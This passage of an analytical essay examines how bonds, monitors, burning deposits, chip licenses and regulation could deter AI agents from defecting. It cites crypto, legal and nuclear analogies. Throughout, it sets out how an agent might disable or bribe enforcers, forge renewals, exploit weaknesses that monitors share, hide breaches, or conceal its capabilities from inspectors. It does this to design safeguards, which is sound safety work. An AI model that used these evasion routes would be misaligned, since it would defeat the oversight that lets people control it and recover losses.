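Budish doubts that a financial system can rely on this penalty. A drop in the coin's price also hurts honest holders, and attackers can profit by betting on it in advance. Suppose an attacker owns coins worth 100 and has also borrowed and sold coins worth 200. If the price halves, the attacker loses 50 on its own coins but gains 100 on the borrowed ones, because it can replace them for 100. Its net profit is 50. To show how large such bets could be, Budish points to the roughly $24 billion in Bitcoin futures outstanding on the major crypto exchanges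 in April 2024.

There is also little evidence on how far prices would fall. Budish says only that an attack on a major cryptocurrency might cause a crash. The double-spends Budish lists hit smaller coins, including Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, and few details of them have been reported. Both coins kept trading. After the seizure on Steem, the value of the 23.6 million coins fell by roughly a fifth, from about $6.3 million to a little over $5 million, but one short-term change in one coin's price isn't enough to tell whether the seizure caused it.

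This penalty is harder to block than a fork in one respect, because each holder can sell without waiting for the others to agree. An agent therefore can't prevent the fall in price by spreading doubt about what others will do, but it can try to hide the breach until it has sold its own coins.

### Courts and guarantors

A court can take property that an agent or its owner keeps outside the blockchain. Budish compares security with and without this kind of outside enforcement to protecting a bank. An ordinary bank robber has to get past the guards, then deal with police reinforcements and the risk of prison. Bitcoin has only the guards, so it must always have enough of them to stop the largest possible robbery. A court can deter many people it never has to try, which spreads its cost over many agreements.

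Legal enforcement can also make collateral cheap. If a court can seize a bank's ordinary assets, the bank can keep earning a return on them while they guarantee its promises. Budish cites estimates that using assets as collateral in this way costs less than 1 percent of their value a year.

An agent's owner could leave the bond with an independent guarantor, such as an insurer. An agent that captured a DAO's vote could then still lose its bond, provided the insurer judged for itself whether a breach had occurred. If the insurance contract pays out according to the DAO's vote, an agent that captures the vote also controls the insurer's payout. The insurer also has to hold the bond in advance or be able to recover its losses from the owner. Otherwise it may compensate the victim while the agent and its owner lose nothing.

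Budish notes that police can protect many places as long as nobody attacks them all at once. That condition may not hold for AI agents that are copies of the same model. Suppose an insurer has reserves of 1,000 and covers 100 agents for 100 each. If the agents fail independently, each with a 2 percent probability, the insurer will almost never face more than the ten claims it can pay. If one flaw makes them all fail together, the insurer will owe 10,000 and can pay only a tenth of it.

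Courts are harder to rush than an online community. They hear both sides and can require witnesses to appear in person, which makes persuasion and impersonation harder. But an agent can move faster than a court. A court can order a company to freeze assets before deciding who owns them, but the order doesn't help if the assets have already left the company. Courts also need someone to hold responsible and a law that covers the conduct, and as Eisenberg's case shows, identifying the person who took the money may not be enough.

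### When do three enforcers count as one?

Suppose three enforcers can each take the bond, and each fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But if they all rely on the same identity check and fail only when an agent deceives it, they fail together with probability 0.1, so the second and third enforcers add no protection. If the shared weakness accounts for half of each enforcer's failures, all three fail with probability of about 0.05, 50 times the probability for independent enforcers.

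The size of the bond needed depends on these figures. Suppose an agent earns 10 by cooperating and would gain 1,000 by defeating all three enforcers. If the enforcers fail independently, the agent's chance of success is too low for defection to be worthwhile even without a bond. Deterring the agent takes a bond of about 42 if half of the failures are shared, and 100 if all are.

These probabilities apply when enforcers fail by accident, but an attacker can make them fail deliberately. Budish makes a similar point about older computer science research on keeping a company's servers in agreement. The company can buy enough spare hardware to make it unlikely that too many servers fail together, but once anyone can join the system, someone may gain by taking over that many on purpose. An agent facing three enforcers would likewise look for something they share, such as a cloud provider, an employee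 or the language model that judges the evidence. Even thousands of separate validators can share a weakness, since a bug in the program that most of them run could make Ethereum finalize an incorrect history.

Adding enforcers also creates more ways to lose a bond unfairly. Suppose each of the three wrongly takes an honest agent's bond with a probability of 2 percent, and all errors are independent:

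| Who can take the bond | A guilty agent keeps it | An honest agent loses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single enforcer | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three together | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Only all three together | 27% | Under 0.001% |

Requiring two of the three enforcers to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. An agent also has to capture two enforcers to keep its bond, and a hostile group has to control two to take a bond unfairly. The advantage shrinks as the enforcers' errors become more alike.

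### Monitors from outside

AI systems may increasingly do the monitoring themselves, and a shared weakness could then spread. In Mohseni's population of generous and selfish AI variants, monitors drawn from the same population let the selfish variants take over once their share exceeds

$$z^{\dagger}=1-\frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}.$$

Here x_a is the share of resources that generous variants leave to people, q₀ is the chance of catching a selfish variant while such variants are rare, and σ is the fraction of its resources that monitors confiscate. With the earlier values of x_a = 0.2 and q₀ = 0.8, confiscating everything instead of half raises this tipping point only from 50 to 75 percent, because a larger penalty can't make up for monitors that no longer report anyone.

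Mohseni therefore advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that detection doesn't get worse as selfish variants spread.

But outside monitors may be less capable. If human monitors catch only 30 percent of selfish variants and confiscate half of what they hold, the expected loss is 15 percent. That is less than the 20 percent that generous variants give up, so selfish variants spread even when they are rare. Confiscating everything would raise the expected loss to 30 percent and stop them. This works only while people can still catch enough of them, and Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AI systems become more capable.

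AI monitors from another developer might be both independent and capable. But they count as outsiders only if the agents they watch can't win them over or deceive them with the same argument. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation, with no sign that the two were colluding. Mohseni argues that if people can no longer enforce the rules themselves, the enforcer has to be either another AI or a constraint inside the agent. People would then have to trust the AI enforcer's values or find a constraint that the agent can't remove.

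## Can forfeiture take effect by default, or be paid in advance?

Backup enforcers help only if at least one of them can still act after the breach. Forfeiture by default works even if no enforcer can act. The agent loses its bond unless the enforcer keeps acting to preserve it, so an agent that disables the enforcer forfeits it.

### A deposit that burns after 30 days

Suppose an agent locks 100 in a smart contract. Every 30 days an enforcer checks the agent's conduct and sends the contract a signed renewal. If a deadline passes without one, the contract never pays the money to anyone, which blockchain users call burning it. At the end of the agreement, the agent gets its 100 back only if the enforcer signs a release.

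On day 10, the agent steals 60 and disables the enforcer. With an ordinary bond, nobody could then collect the deposit, and the agent would end up with 160. With this bond, the deposit burns when the deadline passes on day 30, so the agent ends up with 60 instead of the 100 it would have had if it had behaved.

The agent may still avoid the loss. Let φ be the chance that it gets a valid renewal after the breach, by forging one or by controlling whoever signs. Let ρ be the fraction of the lost asset that it can replace. The threat deters if

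$$G < (1-\varphi)(1-\rho)\,B.$$

A breach that silences the enforcer doesn't have to be detected, because the renewal stops anyway. If the breach leaves the enforcer working, the enforcer still has to detect it and withhold the renewal. With G = 60, B = 100 and nothing replaceable, the deposit deters only if φ is below 40 percent. If the agent could steal more than 100, the deposit would not deter theft even if forgery were impossible.

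Many time-locked deposits instead return the money by default once the date passes, so the agent only has to keep the enforcer from acting until then. A deposit that burns unless it is renewed is also harder for validators to protect. The coalition that Chung and Liu-Zhang describe protects its stake by keeping penalty transactions out of the blocks, but a contract that checks the date before paying out doesn't need a penalty transaction. However, the same coalition could burn honest agents' deposits by keeping their renewals out of the blocks.

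### What false alarms cost

An enforcer may also miss a deadline because of a power cut or a lost password. Suppose it is offline 1 percent of the time and tries to renew only at the last moment. With twelve renewals a year, an honest agent has an 11.4 percent chance of losing its deposit in the first year.

| Chance of missing each renewal | Expected loss in the first year | Chance of still having the deposit after five years |
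| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11.4 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 99.4% |

In the first row, false alarms remove the deterrent. An agent that plans to behave for five years expects to get back only 55 of the 100 it deposited, so it does better by stealing 60 today (ignoring income from honest work). Renewing a few days early reduces the risk, because the deposit then burns only if an outage lasts through all of those days.

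An outage also affects every agent that depends on the same enforcer. If 100 honest agents have each posted 100, one missed deadline destroys 10,000 and leaves none with a deposit to lose. Nobody receives the burned money, so victims of a real breach go uncompensated.

Less frequent renewals would cause fewer false alarms but delay forfeiture. The delay does little harm if the bond is cash, because the agent can't spend the deposit in the meantime. It can matter more if the bond is a resource the agent keeps using. Suppose an agent has a 30-day license for computing that is worth 1 a day to it, and it disables the enforcer ten days after a renewal, when it still needs the computing for 120 days. It can use the computing for 20 more days and then loses the remaining 100. An agent that needed only those 20 days would lose nothing, which is the last-period problem again. An agent that could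 find other computing worth 0.7 a day would lose 30, less than the 60 it stole.

### Chips that stop without a license

Several researchers have proposed licenses of this kind for AI chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that chip makers could add to a chip by updating its firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions. A regulator signs a small file that licenses one specific chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and the license is new, then counts down the cycles as it runs. At zero, it halts until its owner supplies another license. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

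The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. An owner can collect the licenses and load them by hand.

Petrie (2025) proposes moving the check into the hardware in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential operation and work only while they had a recent authorization. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The chip has to stop by default, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

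A fixed deposit of 980 matters less to an AI as it becomes more capable, but the licensed chips it would lose become more valuable to it because it can do more with them. This makes licensing more promising than cash against strong agents, as long as they can't get license renewals or other chips.

Renewals depend on whoever holds the signing keys. A thief with the keys could license any chip indefinitely, and an accident that destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign together. Joint signatures would also help if an agent won over one regulator, but they wouldn't stop an agent that behaves well until its last attack, because the regulators would have no reason to stop renewing its license.

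To limit false alarms, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. A chip in either of Petrie's designs loses its unused allowance when it loses power, so the chips could still stop if a data center lost power while the licensing office was having trouble. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because some threats don't require one and it would interrupt other work on the same system, and proposes slowing chips down by degrees instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a chip that runs at reduced capacity once its license expires. A slowdown reduces the harm from a false alarm, but it also reduces what an agent loses by disabling the enforcer. If the chip still runs at 40 percent of its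 speed, ρ is 0.4, and the agent loses at most 60 of the 100 its computing is worth. Since it also has some chance of getting a renewal, its expected loss is below 60, and the theft of 60 is profitable.

The agent may also use chips that never needed a license. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older data center chips will keep working for a substantial period even if every new one has built-in controls. Licensing would therefore restrain an agent more each year as old chips wear out or fall behind, as long as all the large manufacturers took part.

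These designs remain proposals. In 2024 Petrie thought that chip makers could deploy the firmware version within a year and a hardware version in two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats development time as a major unresolved constraint, since new chips take years to design and longer to displace old ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes beyond export control and proposes letting governments or international bodies pause AI development in general by withholding renewals.

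The US Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, whose location checks would help officials find smuggled chips but wouldn't stop the chips from working. A March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have ended up where they shouldn't. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, probably including this one, to the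 annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### Hostages

People with no court to rely on used hostages for the same purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that each side can make its promise believable by putting something it values in the other's power. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business, where irreversible, specialized investments can serve as hostages. Suppose a manufacturer builds a factory that can use only one supplier's parts. If the manufacturer cheats the supplier and the supplier stops delivering, the factory becomes worthless without anyone having to seize it.

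In notes on Williamson's paper, a reader objects that a hostage works only if the holder would carry out the threat. After a breach, harming the hostage usually gains the holder nothing, so a rational holder may not do it. The chain store has the same problem, since it has no reason to fight its last rival.

If a deposit burns by default, nobody has to carry out the threat, but an enforcer that survives the breach can still sell a renewal. If the agent has stolen 60, it can offer the enforcer 30 to renew the deposit of 100. The enforcer gains 30, since it gets nothing from burned money, and the agent ends up with 130 instead of the 100 it would have had by behaving. Mango Markets' token holders accepted this kind of deal when they let Eisenberg keep part of the money he had taken.

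The enforcer can also extort money from honest agents, who would pay almost 100 to avoid losing their deposits. Dickens and colleagues made the same point about employers who hold bonds. So forfeiture by default works well against an agent that would destroy the enforcer but badly against one that would bribe it, unless the enforcer would itself lose something by selling renewals.

### Retaliation after the government is gone

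Schelling saw the nuclear balance as a modern exchange of hostages, in which each side's population is in the other's power. An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it. To prevent this, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985.

Former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts of how automatic the system was. According to Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, a senior official would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then indicated a nuclear strike on Soviet soil, the system checked its links to the military command. If the links still worked and no further signs of attack followed for a while, it shut down. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a bunker. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* likewise says that,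 according to more recent reporting, people are still very much involved.

Yarynich later called keeping the system secret utter stupidity, the journalist David Hoffman recalls in West Hawaii Today (2012). Retaliation can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. The same applies to an AI agent that doesn't know, or doubts, that its deposit will burn. Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of φ, just as it depends on the agent's own estimate of its chance of success.

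Britain leaves the decision about retaliation to people. Each new prime minister writes letters that stay locked in the safes of the country's missile submarines. A commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the government opens the letter. Farley (2008), summarizing a BBC program, lists the choices: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the submarine under American or Australian command. In 2026 the defense ministry said, in response to an information request, that it has no record of prime ministers' options (Pashby, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*).

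In the same program, Denis Healey, a former defense secretary, said he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed the country. He had to hide this during exercises to keep his job. In an older interview, former prime minister James Callaghan said he would have retaliated. An enemy could not know which view the letter's writer held.

A threat this severe can deter even an attacker who strongly doubts it will be carried out. If an attacker would gain 60 and lose 10,000 to retaliation, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is more than enough to deter it. For the same gain, a deposit of 100 deters an agent only if the chance of forfeiture is above 60 percent. Few bonds are large enough to work when the agent thinks the enforcer will probably give in.

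A very severe penalty can deter even when people doubt it will be carried out, but its severity also makes accidental triggering intolerable. If a deposit of 100 has a 0.1 percent chance a year of burning by mistake, the expected loss is 0.1 a year. The same rate for a nuclear launch would mean about a 4 percent chance of an accidental war over 40 years. In September 1983, while engineers were still working on Perimeter, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Yarynich himself came to fear that forces kept ready to launch at short notice could start a war by mistake.

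Slow checks reduce that danger. British commanders are supposed to run a series of tests before they open the letter. Arms Control Wonk (2007) describes one of the last tests as listening over several days for the BBC's morning news program. Days of checking make sense for a submarine that can stay hidden, but they help less if an AI agent can use the time to replace what it is about to lose. People in the chain of command also make an accident less likely, but any of them might refuse to act, as Healey said he would have.

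### Payment before the end of the world

When nobody would be left to collect a payment, it has to be made in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, bet on the end of the world this way. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking around on Earth on that date.

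If Yudkowsky is right, he gets to use $100 and never has to repay it. If Caplan is right, he doubles his money over 13 years, a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. He regards the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below that rate. At a real interest rate of 2 percent, the $200 is worth about $155 in 2017, so Yudkowsky can expect to gain if he puts the chance of doom above about 35 percent.

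Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet with the same deadline, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500. Because less than four years remain, the chance of doom must be about 46 percent for Colbourn to come out ahead by the same calculation. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet Colbourn has taken, for €10,000, which runs to the end of 2027.

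Caplan still has to collect in 2030, but only if the world and its courts still exist. Neither bet was meant to deter anyone, and neither could, because the pessimist has the money whatever the builders of AI do next.

The same is true of a fee that the owner of an AI agent pays in advance. Suppose honest work would bring the owner 40 and a disabling defection would bring 100. A fee of 30 reduces these to 10 and 70, so defection still pays 60 more. The fee may even deter honest owners while letting in those who plan to defect. Someone who could earn only 20 by honest work will stay out, while someone who plans to defect will pay the 30 and still come out 70 ahead.

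A refund changes this, because if the owner pays 70 and gets it back after good conduct, honesty brings 40 and defection brings 30. The deposit that burns is such a payment, made in advance and returned only if the enforcer agrees. But anyone who can take control of that decision can also take the refund, so a refundable fee deters a disabling defection only if the agent can't control who gets refunds.

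A fee paid in advance can influence conduct if it buys a more reliable enforcer. An existing bond is then more likely to be collected, which may be enough for it to deter defection. Advance payment also limits what a victim can lose, as when people produce goods for a stronger AI only after it has paid for them.

### Rules that apply before the harm

Liability law has a similar problem with people who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (2005) examines two remedies, requiring anyone who takes up a risky activity to have a minimum level of assets and requiring them to buy liability insurance. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 of harm, and a precaution that costs 20 would cut its probability from 5 to 1 percent. A company with assets of 1,000 takes the precaution because it lowers its expected payments by 40. A company with only 300 would lower them by just 12, so it doesn't take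 the precaution. Requiring assets of more than 500 would make the precaution worthwhile, but it would also shut out smaller companies whose work does more good than harm.

Insurance lets smaller companies take part. It encourages care if the insurer can see whether the company takes the precaution and can lower the premium by 40 when it does. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves the 20 by skipping the precaution.

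If an agent could disable whoever collects, an asset requirement is just a larger bond, and insurance leaves the insurer paying for a breach, with no one to recover the money from. Regulation doesn't depend on later payment, because an inspector can insist on a precaution before anyone starts, even if the company has nothing to lose. Shavell finds a stronger case for regulation over liability where injurers couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and the company often knows this better.

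For AI agents, a rule of this kind might forbid operators from giving an agent access to the keys that renew its own license, and let inspectors check before the agent starts work. The rule removes the opportunity to defect, so it works regardless of how much the agent would gain or whether it values its bond. But it depends on inspectors correctly judging what the agent can do, and in Mohseni's model, highly capable systems have a reason to hide their capabilities. Inspectors would also have to check again whenever the agent or its tools changed, while they could still stop it.
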